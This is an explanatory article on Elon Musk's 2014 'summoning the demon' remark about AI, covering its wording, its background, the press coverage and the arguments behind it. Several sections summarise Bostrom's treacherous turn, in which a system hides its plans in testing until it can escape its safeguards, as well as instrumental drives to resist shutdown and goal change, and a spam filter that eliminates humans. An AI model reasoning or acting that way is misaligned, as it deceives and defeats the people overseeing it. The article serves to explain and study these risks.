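# Elon Musk's 2014 "summoning the demon" remark about AI and its reception

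## What did Musk say at MIT in October 2014, and what led him to say it?

On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla, took questions from an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Asked about artificial intelligence (AI), he said that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, that governments should perhaps oversee it, and that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". His answer became one of the best-known warnings about AI. People have since said it contributed to the spread of public worry about the technology and to the founding of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which Musk helped to set up in 2015.

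Musk's answer at MIT was at least his fourth warning about AI that year, though many people take it for his first. Emerj, a research site on AI in business, searched for everything Musk himself had said or written on the subject, because it found that most articles repeated one reporter's version of another's account. Its list starts in April 2014.

### The terms, and what AI could do in 2014

An existential threat, or existential risk, is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. An asteroid large enough to leave no survivors would count, but a war that killed millions and left the survivors able to rebuild would not. Musk was therefore ranking AI against a short list of dangers, though it is unclear whether by "biggest" he meant the most probable of them or the hardest to survive.

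Musk was warning about future AI, not the systems of 2014, which were all narrow, meaning built for one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Discover's 2017 article *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* illustrated the gap with a program that excels at chess but fails when asked to describe a chair. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Such a system raises the control problem, the question of how people could keep a system more capable than themselves doing what they intend. The makers of an ordinary machine can watch for a fault and turn it off, but that is a weaker safeguard against a system that plans better than they do and can foresee being shut off.

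In 2014 all of this lay in the future, and most people thought it was a long way off. Musk's listeners at MIT had never used a machine that could hold a conversation on any subject they liked. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought that January, was one of the most ambitious AI laboratories, and it was known for a program that taught itself to play old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, a news report first published in The Independent and kept online by the Oxford Martin School, listed some current "breakthroughs": a phone keyboard that worked out how words fit together, software that spotted odd behaviour on a company's network, and a bedside computer to entertain hospital patients. It also quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, who expected machines to learn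 basic vision, basic sound processing, basic control of movement and "basic language abilities" by the end of the decade.

### The question and the answer

Musk was speaking at a three-day symposium for the hundredth anniversary of MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics, an event unrelated to AI. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* described a gathering of astronauts, including Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins of Apollo 11, with one recurring theme, sending more people into space. Musk appeared on the third day, in a one-on-one conversation with the head of the department, Jaime Peraire. Before AI came up, Musk said that SpaceX might try to land a Falcon 9 booster on a floating platform as early as December, and described a colony on Mars as "insurance" against human extinction on Earth.

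SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk*, written the same day, describes an hour-and-a-half session in which Peraire asked about half the questions and the audience, many of them students, asked the rest. Its long summary covers reusable rockets, propulsive landing, one-way trips to Mars, and whether humanity should spend more on lipstick than on colonising another planet. It mentions AI only briefly near the end, in a list of "other topics" that also includes space elevators and hyperloops. MIT News left out the AI answer. The answer seems to have been a digression for people who had come to hear about aerospace.

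International Business Times' widely read *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* misidentified the interviewer, reporting that Musk spoke for 80 minutes with MIT's president, Rafael Reif. MIT's photographs and text, and SpacePolicyOnline's report, all identify the interviewer as Peraire. Reif addressed the symposium that day, which may explain the mistake.

The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, which printed the fullest transcript, places the question about AI at one hour, seven minutes and 20 seconds into MIT's video. The questioner suggested that AI might be the biggest game-changer ever, and asked whether Musk planned to enter the field, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was anywhere near ready for real use. Musk gave only his general thoughts, without addressing his plans or how close the technology was.

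Musk began by saying that people should be "very careful" about artificial intelligence. He said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", and then said again that people needed to be very careful. Others who quoted his guess tended to drop both hedges, "guess" and "probably".

In his next sentence, Musk said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that regulators should oversee work on AI, perhaps both nationally and internationally, so that "we don't do something very foolish". He named no law or agency and did not say which kinds of work they should oversee. Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) introduced the passage as a strong suggestion that there must be strict regulations, which is much firmer than the words it then quoted.

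Musk then compared developing AI to "summoning the demon." He reminded the audience of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. "Doesn't work out," Musk said. In such stories, the magician draws the pentagram, a five-pointed star, to hold the demon in place and keeps holy water in case the star fails, so the man in Musk's example loses control even though he has taken precautions.

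In a lighthearted follow-up, Musk was asked whether this meant no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars. HAL is the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on the astronauts in its care. Musk answered that HAL would be easy, and that the AI he had in mind would be far more complex and would put HAL to shame. "That's like a puppy dog," he said of HAL. Silicon UK worded the middle of this reply slightly differently, but the meaning was the same.

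The next questioner asked how SpaceX planned to use telecommunications, and Musk had to ask her to repeat the question. He had been "thinking about the AI thing for a second", according to Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage*. That article also claimed that Musk had frightened himself too badly to concentrate for a few minutes, but the remark it quotes mentions only a second. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), written by a reporter at the conference, mentions his request to repeat the question but no lapse lasting minutes. The lapse is still slight evidence that he was sincere, since someone reciting a prepared line does not usually lose track of the next question.

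### How the printed versions differ

The quotation circulates in several forms. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge printed Musk's answer within days. CNNMoney's *Elon Musk warns against unleashing artificial intelligence 'demon'* (2014) survives as a copy on a blog. The Guardian's wording survives in Manchester University's *A.I. “is our biggest existential threat*, compiled from two of the newspaper's articles.

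| Printed by | The guess | How the story opens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Dot, Salon, CSER, Business Insider | "had to guess" | "You know those stories" | "Doesn't work out" |
| Live Science | "were to guess" | "You know all those stories" | "It doesn't work out" |
| Emerj | not quoted | "You know all those stories" | "doesn't work out" |
| Manchester University, after The Guardian | "had to guess" | "In all those stories" | "Doesn't work out" |
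| Oxford Martin School, after The Independent | "were to guess like" | "In all those stories" | "Didn't work out" |
| CNNMoney | not quoted | "In all those stories" | "Didn't work out" |

Counting outlets is a poor way to choose between these versions. The Daily Dot and Salon both credit the technology site TechCrunch, and CSER and Business Insider have the same words, so the four in the first row probably come from a single transcription. The "didn't" versions may also share a source. Emerj noted that the Washington Post covered the remark before MIT's video went up, and Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, took the story from the Post.

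Live Science and Emerj are more useful here, because Live Science had a reporter at the event and Emerj worked from MIT's video. Both have "doesn't", which is very likely what Musk said. The choice between "had to guess" and "were to guess" is closer to even. Neither difference matters much. "Doesn't" makes the failure a general rule about people who summon demons, while "didn't" only finishes the story, but his point is the same in either tense.

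Other changes altered the meaning more. International Business Times and SpacePolicyOnline both wrote of summoning "a demon", where every transcript has "the demon". The Independent opened its story with the phrase "biggest existential threat there is" in quotation marks, but those words do not appear in the longer quotation printed just below, where Musk is guessing and says "probably".

The transcripts also lose the tone. Salon marked laughter from the audience after the last line. CNNMoney reported some laughs slightly earlier, at the man who is sure of himself, and said Musk smiled before delivering the ending. Emerj noted a wink. Musk told the story as a joke with a punchline, and the audience laughed, but readers who saw only the sentence about the demon in a headline couldn't have known that.

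### What Musk had said before

Musk's worry about AI seems to go back to a conversation with Hassabis about Mars. In 2012, not long after they first met at a conference, Hassabis toured SpaceX while seeking Musk's investment in DeepMind. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would give people an escape from overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. According to Gizmodo's retelling of a New York Times history of OpenAI, Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there. On this account, that remark started Musk's preoccupation with AI. The story was told years afterwards, and origin stories tend to get neater with retelling, but it fits what Musk said in public in 2014, when the idea of an AI that pursues people to Mars came up repeatedly.

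Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. He also invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company whose co-founder, Scott Phoenix, wanted to build a machine with a human way of thinking and no need for food or rest. Live Science dated the Vicarious investment to 2013 and named the Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher as fellow investors in a $40 million round. The Guardian dated Musk's investment to March 2014. The later date is more likely, because a television interviewer spoke of the investment as recent in June 2014.

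Musk's first recorded public comment on the danger of AI, according to Emerj's list, was banter in a filmed conversation with the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson for Inc. magazine in April 2014. They were discussing the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. Jurvetson mentioned that SpaceX's data centre was named Cyberdyne Systems, after the fictional company that builds the network. A photograph confirmed that a sign with the name existed.

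The first extended exchange came on Tuesday 17 June on the business channel CNBC, just after SpaceX had taken first place in the channel's list of disruptive companies. *Elon Musk* (Newman, 2014) identifies the interviewers as Kelly Evans and Julia Boorstin. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk fears the potential dangerous outcomes of artificial intelligence* (2014), on the website of the radio host Glenn Beck, includes a long extract. Boorstin asked why Musk, who said that he was not really an investor, had put money into Vicarious. He replied that he was not seeking a return but liked to "keep an eye on what's going on", because he thought there was potentially a dangerous outcome.

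The interviewers were taken aback, and Evans asked what dangers he saw that anybody could do something about. "I don't know," said Musk. He brought up *Terminator* himself, and when Boorstin pressed him, he made the often overlooked point that the people who built the AI in the film did not expect the result. He compared this to the Monty Python sketch in which nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. When Evans suggested that people might escape to Mars, Musk replied, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly," as Weiss (2014) recorded in *Elon Musk*. Newman complained that Musk had few ideas about how to stop any of this, which was fair, judging by the interview.

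On the night of 2 August (some copies of the posts are dated 3 August, probably because of time zones), Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter. The new book, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what happens if machines surpass people in general intelligence. "We need to be super careful with AI," Musk wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second post he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* noted that Musk also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which argues that superintelligence could threaten human existence.

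Musk also joined CSER's advisory board around this time, several months before the MIT answer according to the centre's note on it. This helps to explain his vocabulary. In June he had talked about a film, but "existential threat" comes from the academics around Bostrom and the Cambridge centre, who had used such language for years to describe dangers to the whole species.

Shortly before the MIT event, Musk gave two more interviews about AI. He told CNN's Rachel Crane that he had wanted to see whether AI companies were "taking the right safety precautions". At a Vanity Fair conference on 6 October, he said that machine intelligence was advancing much faster than almost anyone realised, even in Silicon Valley. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported that he also imagined there a self-improving system whose goals were harmful to people, using a spam filter as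 his example.

Musk's answer at MIT was less new than its fame suggests. He had already called AI dangerous on television, compared it with nuclear weapons, and said that its builders would be caught by surprise. In August he had called AI "potentially" worse than nuclear weapons, but in October he went further and said it was probably the worst danger of all. He was also now inclined towards regulation, whereas on CNBC in June he had not known what anyone could do. Emerj's author thought that the remark about regulation, which few people remember, revealed more about Musk's attitude than the one about the demon, and it is hard to disagree.

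None of the earlier statements on Emerj's list mentions a demon, and it is uncertain where Musk got the image. Emerj suggested that it may have come from *Daemon*, a thriller by Daniel Suarez about a computer program that goes on acting after its creator's death, because a mention of the novel appears directly beneath the August post about Bostrom's book. This is a guess based on the similar names, and stories about men who summon demons are common enough that Musk could have thought of the image without the novel.

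### The comment on Edge.org

About three weeks after the symposium, Musk said when he expected the danger to arrive. Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers publish conversations and respond to one another, had run "The Myth of AI", a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on the control problem, described the piece as partly a response to much-repeated comments by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking (MIRI, 2014). In a passage quoted by Dataconomy, Lanier named both men as respected figures who now held that AI was an existential threat and "must be stopped". Musk had said something close to the first claim at MIT, but he had asked for care and oversight, not for AI to be stopped.

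A response from Musk appeared briefly beneath the conversation, and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reproduced it from a screenshot. Musk wrote that progress in artificial general intelligence was "incredibly fast", at a pace close to exponential, and that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could have any idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. He added that he was normally very much in favour of technology and had never raised the issue until recent months, which agrees with the dates on Emerj's list. Other copies have "artificial intelligence" instead of "artificial general intelligence", but the meaning is the same because Musk said in brackets that he was not referring to narrow AI.

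Five to ten years from November 2014 means late 2019 to late 2024. Musk did not say what he counted as seriously dangerous, so it is unclear how much of a forecast this was. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that there is a wide range of possible dangers between the flash crash of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within the hour, and an AI that destroys everything. It also described Musk's dates as rather soon compared with most people's.

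Musk ended the comment by writing that the leading AI firms had taken great steps to ensure safety. They recognised the danger, he wrote, and believed that they could "shape and control the digital superintelligences" and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet. "That remains to be seen," he added. The confidence he described is that of the man with the pentagram in his October remark, which suggests fairly directly that he had these companies in mind then.

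Accounts of how the comment appeared and vanished conflict. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reported that Musk posted it himself and that it disappeared minutes later. According to SlashGear, a spokesperson told the news site Mashable that Musk had written the words in an email and had not meant them for publication. The spokesperson was in a position to know, and this account would explain the hurried removal, though a spokesperson might also prefer it to the alternative. In both accounts, Musk wrote the comment. If it was a private email, it counts against the suspicion that his talk of demons was showmanship, because it was more alarming than what he had told the audience at MIT.

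Musk held to this view on 19 November, when Zuckerberg invited him to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory, who tried to talk him out of his fears. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to Yann LeCun, who headed the laboratory and was at the dinner. His account appears in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

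## What does the comparison with summoning a demon claim?

At MIT, Musk referred only to "those stories" and relied on his audience to know them. The most famous is the legend of Faust, a scholar who calls up a devil to get knowledge and pleasure in exchange for his soul. Johann Spies, a Frankfurt printer, published a book of Faust tales in 1587, and Christopher Marlowe soon turned the legend into a play. The legend fits Musk's remark only loosely, because Faust loses his soul under the terms of a bargain he accepted, not because a barrier fails.

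The man with the pentagram and the holy water comes from a related kind of tale, in which a conjurer makes no pact and trusts his equipment. Goethe's *Faust* of 1808 has a similar scene. Faust has drawn a pentagram on the threshold of his study but left one corner slightly open, so the devil Mephistopheles can get in but not out. Faust is pleased to have caught him, but Mephistopheles has spirits sing Faust to sleep and calls a rat to gnaw through the line. The pentagram held for a while but failed because Mephistopheles thought of a way to escape that Faust had not foreseen.

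Each part of Musk's story has a counterpart in AI. The conjurer is the developer, and the demon is a system far more capable than the people who made it. The pentagram is whatever confines the system, such as a test computer with no internet connection. The holy water is what people would use if the confinement failed, most obviously an off switch. The pentagram and the holy water both act on the demon from outside. AI developers can at least try to build a system with good aims, which has no equivalent in these stories.

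The comparison makes four claims: an AI system would act on its own aims, its makers would create it deliberately, they would be overconfident in their safeguards, and they could not undo the mistake. Musk stated only the overconfidence outright, when he described the man who is sure he can control the demon. Demons have aims of their own, and the word "summoning" implies a deliberate act. "Doesn't work out" could describe a mishap that people survive, but Musk had just called AI an existential threat, which by definition allows no recovery.

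Musk gave no reasons for these claims. The claim about purpose hardly needs any, since DeepMind and Vicarious were openly trying to build machines with general intelligence. The best arguments for the other claims come from Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* Musk had recommended that August, and from Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had written about the dangers of learning machines more than fifty years earlier.

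### Aims of its own

Comparing AI to a demon does not explain where a machine's goals would come from. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper behind a chapter of *Superintelligence*, addresses this question with two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that, in principle, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine might therefore have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

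Bostrom answers the objection that a really intelligent being would see that such a goal is worthless, or would grasp what is morally right and act on it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. In the same way, a machine could plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to see moral facts or be moved by them, so we can't count on intelligence to make it good. The reply works, but partly because the thesis is modest. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not which would be easy to build, so it doesn't show that the machines people build will be bad.

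The reason for alarm comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different systems would probably pursue them. A system with a goal for the future is more likely to achieve it if the system is still running, so it has a reason to avoid being shut off even if it has no fear of death. It has similar reasons to keep anyone from changing its goal, to become more capable and to acquire resources. Even a small goal may not limit it. Bostrom imagines a machine told to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because each check makes success slightly more certain. If checking takes away nothing else it values, the machine has no reason to stop.

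In this argument, people are possible threats to the machine's plans and a source of material. But Bostrom says the case for unlimited acquisition applies most clearly to a system with no serious rivals and with technology that lets it expand easily. For a weaker system, the effort of acquiring more might outweigh the benefit. The argument also assumes that the system pursues a lasting goal as far as it can, which not every useful program does.

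The demon comparison is about half right. A demon arrives with its own goals, while Bostrom's machine gets its final goal from its makers, whether or not they chose it well. It then works out for itself how to achieve that goal, which could include resisting them. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to give a machine a good goal. *Review of SuperIntelligence*, a critical essay on Bostrom's book, disputes that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement. If the critic is right, the danger would be manageable even if both theses were true.

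### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener thought that giving a machine the right purpose was hard, even when machines could do little. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He pointed to a checkers program that learned from its games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Such machines may also act too fast for anyone to follow and correct. In that case, Wiener wrote, people need to make certain that the machine's purpose is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

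His examples are about badly stated goals. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsellable bottles, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games wins on points, under rules that don't count the survival of the country it is fighting for. People now call this problem a misspecified goal, an objective that a system pursues as written but that differs from what its makers wanted.

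Wiener, too, turned to stories about magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. The broom has no malice toward the boy, and the paw delivers exactly the sum requested. A few years later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener wrote that magic in these tales gives "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Another of his examples, the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, doesn't fit this description. The genie is malicious, having sworn to kill whoever frees him from his jar, and is much closer to Musk's demon than to the broom.

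Musk had himself used an example like that of the broom about two weeks before he spoke at MIT, at a Vanity Fair conference. (It probably took place on 8 October, the date given by International Business Times.) He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which a machine makes itself more capable and then uses the gain to improve itself again. He said that such a machine would have "a very bad effect" if its utility function was harmful to humanity. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a score, and the machine picks the action that it expects to score highest. Musk gave the example of a machine whose function is only about removing spam, and which determines that "the best way of getting rid of spam is getting rid of humans". The audience laughed, as the MIT audience later did.

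Let S be the number of spam messages that reach anyone from now on, and let the utility of the machine in Musk's example be U = −S, so that the best possible score is zero. If spammers send a billion messages and the filter stops 999 in every 1,000, a million get through and U is −1,000,000. A filter ten times better scores −100,000. However good the filtering becomes, the score is likely to stay below zero while there are people to send spam and find ways round the filter. If there are no people, S is zero, and because U contains no term for human life, their deaths don't lower the score. An ordinary filter never compares these outcomes because it can only move messages between folders. Musk needed the machine in his story to improve itself so that it would have a wider choice of actions.

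His version doesn't explain why the machine would kill everyone when destroying every mail server would also bring S to zero, with much less trouble. Instrumental convergence can supply a reason. The survivors would rebuild e-mail and try to switch off the machine, so S is only sure to stay at zero once they are gone. The spam story therefore requires both a badly written goal and a machine that looks far enough ahead to treat its operators as an obstacle and is strong enough to act against them.

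A programmer might try to fix the function by subtracting a large penalty for every death. The machine could then score well by keeping everyone alive and preventing them from ever writing to one another. Someone could forbid that too, and so on, but Wiener's point was that the designer of such a machine has to foresee every step. A machine clever enough to plan all this would probably know what "get rid of spam" meant, but knowing that would not change its behaviour if its makers had built it to maximise U. Its understanding is a better argument against giving a powerful machine a one-line formula than for expecting the machine to do what its makers meant.

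The spam filter example shows how a harmless request might end in disaster without any human or machine wanting it. But nobody in that example takes precautions, because nobody is afraid of a spam filter. The demon comparison describes people who know they are dealing with something dangerous and go ahead because they trust their precautions, which is how Musk described the leading AI companies in his comment on Edge.org. It doesn't explain how the danger arises. An engineer would learn more from the spam filter example, which is also the better argument.

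### Safeguards and second chances

Bostrom uses what he calls the treacherous turn to explain how competent people could be wrong about their safeguards. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, he imagines researchers who test a promising system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. For years, machines have become safer as they became smarter. Driverless cars, for example, crash less often as they improve. The new system also cooperates more reliably as its intelligence grows, so the researchers let it out. But a weak system does best by cooperating whatever its goal is, and a strong one may not, so the sandbox tests don't show how the system will behave once it is strong and free.

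The system need not have been deceiving anyone at the start. Bostrom supposes that its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money. Later it becomes capable enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. If it is not yet strong enough to do this without being stopped, it has a reason to hide the idea until it is.

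A dangerous AI system might behave well in tests until it can get around its safeguards, like a demon that stays inside the pentagram until it finds a way out. This is the best argument for Musk's third sentence, about the man who is sure of himself. But if safe and dangerous systems would both behave well in tests, even a long run of good results is weak evidence against the theory. People who want to settle the question need other evidence, such as a way to inspect how a system reaches its decisions. The argument also assumes that the system learns to hide its plans before it makes a clumsy attempt that reveals them.

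Wiener had a simpler reason for doubting safeguards. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding if it breaks, because they know that pumps can explode. Wiener thought such failsafe devices useful against known dangers but of "very little value against a danger whose nature has not been already recognized". Bostrom and Wiener describe ways in which precautions can fail, but their arguments don't support "Doesn't work out" as a rule without exceptions.

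*The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014), already in print when Musk spoke, is also about overconfidence. A flock of sparrows wants an owl to help build nests and look after the old and the young. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls before they bring one home. The others think that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and they set off to look for one. Unlike Musk's summoner, who relies on a pentagram, the sparrows have no means of control and plan to deal with the problem afterwards. Bostrom leaves the fable without an ending, whereas Musk's story can end only with the summoner failing to control the demon.

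Wiener and Bostrom gave different reasons why the mistake might be irreversible. Wiener argued that a machine may work so much faster than its operators that they don't know when to turn it off until it is too late. Bostrom argued that a system with a decisive advantage could defeat any attempt to stop it. Both arguments depend on how far ahead of people the system gets, and how quickly. Old stories don't settle the question, because they disagree. In two of them the mistake is undone. The sorcerer comes home in time to stop the broom, and the fisherman who freed the genie flatters him back into the jar, seals it and throws it into the sea.

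Musk's request for regulation seems inconsistent with the demon story. If everyone who summons a demon loses control of it, the lesson is not to summon demons, and overseeing the summoning would not help. Either he did not mean that summoners always lose control, or the oversight he had in mind included the power to forbid some work altogether, but he didn't say which.

### Where the comparison breaks down

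A demon exists before anyone summons it, hates people and arrives complete, whereas people build an AI system, test it and change it gradually. Several older stories are closer to that process. The May 2014 paper *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* discusses two of them as sources for how people imagine robots. In the legend of the golem, a rabbi makes a servant out of clay and has to deactivate it every Sabbath, and in most versions he forgets once and it becomes a monster. Mary Shelley's Frankenstein refuses to make a companion for his creature, and the harm follows from that. In both stories the maker makes an avoidable mistake, while Musk's conjurer makes no particular mistake after deciding to summon the demon.

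The difference matters because people who build a thing have some influence over what it pursues. *Superintelligence* distinguishes capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. The pentagram and the holy water are both capability control. Developers can also study a faulty version, correct it and test it again, which a conjurer cannot do with a demon. Still, they may not fully understand what they build. Wiener observed that when a machine learns its own methods, its designer loses sight of many of the steps by which it reaches a conclusion. Gradual development helps most if faults appear while the system is still weak, but the treacherous turn describes how they might stay hidden until it is strong.

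The demon comparison fits AI worst in suggesting malevolence. Bostrom opened his 2012 paper by warning against attributing human passions to machines. He compared this to old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, which assume that the alien would share human tastes and find her attractive. A demon's hatred of people is also a human passion. Someone who takes the comparison seriously will look for hostility in AI systems and be reassured not to find any, although the spam filter in Musk's example would be dangerous without being hostile. A reader who finds the comparison silly may dismiss the whole worry, as many of Musk's critics did.

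### Scholars on the remark, and earlier demons

Scholars of religion and of metaphor have mostly mentioned the remark in passing. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, contrasted it with the idea of a "God-like" AI in an interview, Farsight's *Deus in Machina*. Talk of AI as a god draws on a simplified picture of an all-knowing, all-powerful deity, and people talk of demons when they expect the power without the goodness. Singler describes a spectrum from the metaphorical to the metaphysical and says it is often unclear where a speaker stands, though some people take the demonic reading literally. Musk delivered the remark with a smile and a punchline, which puts him near the metaphorical end.

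Shira Chess, a media scholar at the University of Georgia, is more interested in who holds the power. In *A Demon in a Box?*, Chess treats Musk's demon as similar to Bostrom's later comparison of creating AI to creating a genie. The two differ, though, because the danger with a genie is a badly worded command, while the danger with a demon is that its restraints will fail. Chess makes a stronger point about power. A conjurer binds a demon because it is more powerful than he is, and in Musk's story he appears to be the only person in danger. Looking only at the conjurer and the demon hides the companies doing the summoning and the power they have over everyone else.

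The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons people have used for AI. It groups "demon" with "god-like AI" under supernatural entities and notes that such images emphasise to policymakers a force beyond human understanding or control. Maas does not think a metaphor can be simply wrong, but he warns that it may leave out an important trait or suggest one that AI lacks. How much this affects policy is uncertain. In a 2011 experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more inclined to favour policing and punishment than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured these remedies. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) argues more generally that modern AI is too unlike anything before it for such comparisons to be trusted, which would also count against the broom and the owl.

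Others had used this kind of image for thinking machines before Musk. In the late 1950s the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge designed a pattern-recognition system called Pandemonium, in which small programs that he called demons signalled what they had detected, but these demons were helpful. Wiener came much closer to Musk's image in *God and Golem, Inc.*, which has a preface dated August 1963. He compared the inventor of a learning machine that plays games to God in the Book of Job, who plays against the Devil, one of his own creatures, and might conceivably lose. He also described using automation for selfish or destructive ends as sorcery. Musk's criticism differs from this charge of sorcery because he faults the summoner for thinking he can control what he calls up, rather than for having bad aims.

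The closest thing to an actual summoning is "The Rites of Cyberspace", a ritual composed in 1990 by Don Webb, a writer and a priest of an occult group called the Temple of Set. According to Chess, the ritual calls on XaTuring, an internet god in the form of a great worm, to make the network conscious. Users are meant to perform it when they log in to each new service. Webb took no precautions against XaTuring. He explained decades later that he meant to give machines intelligence and then ask them to do nice things for him.

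## How did the press and its readers take the remark?

Musk spoke on a Friday, and the first accounts, by SpacePolicyOnline and MIT News, gave little or no attention to his answer about AI. By Monday, The Independent, Time and The Christian Science Monitor had reported it, and readers of the technology forum Slashdot had begun a thread that eventually reached 583 comments.

### How the story spread

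The Washington Post was among the first outlets to report the remark, and others, including Time, based their stories on the article by its reporter, Matt McFarland. Bednar (2014), writing for the science site redOrbit, drew on reports from the Post, SlashGear and Mashable.

Other reports trace back to TechCrunch. According to Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site, TechCrunch found the point in MIT's long video where Musk's answer begins. Anyone could then check his words in a couple of minutes.

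Bednar and Entrepreneur magazine, both relying on the Post, wrote that scientists increasingly favoured oversight of AI, when Musk had said that he himself was increasingly inclined to favour it. The error probably began as a single mishearing that one outlet copied from another, and it made his tentative opinion look like a trend among experts.

The story broke widely on Sunday 26 October. CNET published its report at 10:09 a.m. Californian time, and CNNMoney followed 36 minutes later. The Independent's report has the same date. At about five that afternoon, a member of Democratic Underground, a left-of-centre American political forum, posted extracts from all three reports in one thread.

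On Monday, Fortune's website also ran Time's report, and Entrepreneur and The Christian Science Monitor published their own. AI researchers seem to have appeared in the coverage only later in the week. On Thursday, Subrealism's blog post *elon musk's fears not completely crazy?* (2014) quoted a Computerworld article in which American university researchers gave their views. On Friday, InvestSMART's *Tesla boss gets the AI jitters* (2014) reprinted an AI researcher's reply from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public.

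### Ten reports compared

The table compares ten early reports, including three from smaller technology sites. Williams's *Could It Be SATAN?!* appeared on HotHardware, and eTeknix published a report with similar content. Adhikari's *Elon Musk Calls for Preventive AI Demon Wrangling* (2014) appeared on TechNewsWorld. The judgements of tone are approximate because several reports mix jokes with explanation.

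| Report | Phrase in the headline | Call for regulation | Other people quoted | Main tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNMoney | "unleashing artificial intelligence 'demon'" | Kept | Marc Andreessen, an investor | Explanation |
| Oxford Martin School, after The Independent | "summoning the demon" | Left out | Demis Hassabis, from earlier | Alarm |
| Kedmey, for Time | "like 'summoning the demon'" | Kept, but firmer | Nobody | Alarm |
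| Live Science | "Biggest Existential Threat" | Kept | Nobody | Explanation |
| The Christian Science Monitor | "Will the machines take over?" | Kept, but firmer | Roger McNamee, an investor | Explanation |
| International Business Times | "Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola" | Kept, but firmer | Stephen Hawking, from earlier | Alarm |
| The Daily Dot | "summoning the demon" | Kept | Nobody | Joke |
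| Williams | "Could It Be SATAN?!" | Kept | Nobody | Joke |
| TechNewsWorld | "Preventive AI Demon Wrangling" | Kept | Four industry analysts | Explanation |
| eTeknix | "Akin to 'Summoning the Demon'" | Left out | Nobody | Alarm |

Eight of the ten reports included Musk's call for regulation, but none put it in the headline. Seven headlines mentioned the demon or Satan, and only TechNewsWorld's, which referred to "preventive" wrangling, hinted at oversight. eTeknix quoted Musk's hope that "we don't do something very foolish" but cut the first half of the sentence, where he proposed oversight to avoid it.

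None of the ten quoted an AI researcher's opinion of the remark. CNNMoney reported a Twitter response to Musk from Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape. It described Andreessen as "on the same page" as Musk, then interpreted his response as telling people not to be "freaked out". Musk replied that these would be famous last words, if any humans were left alive to hear them. Andreessen answered, "Sadly, that also means you'll get no credit for being right."

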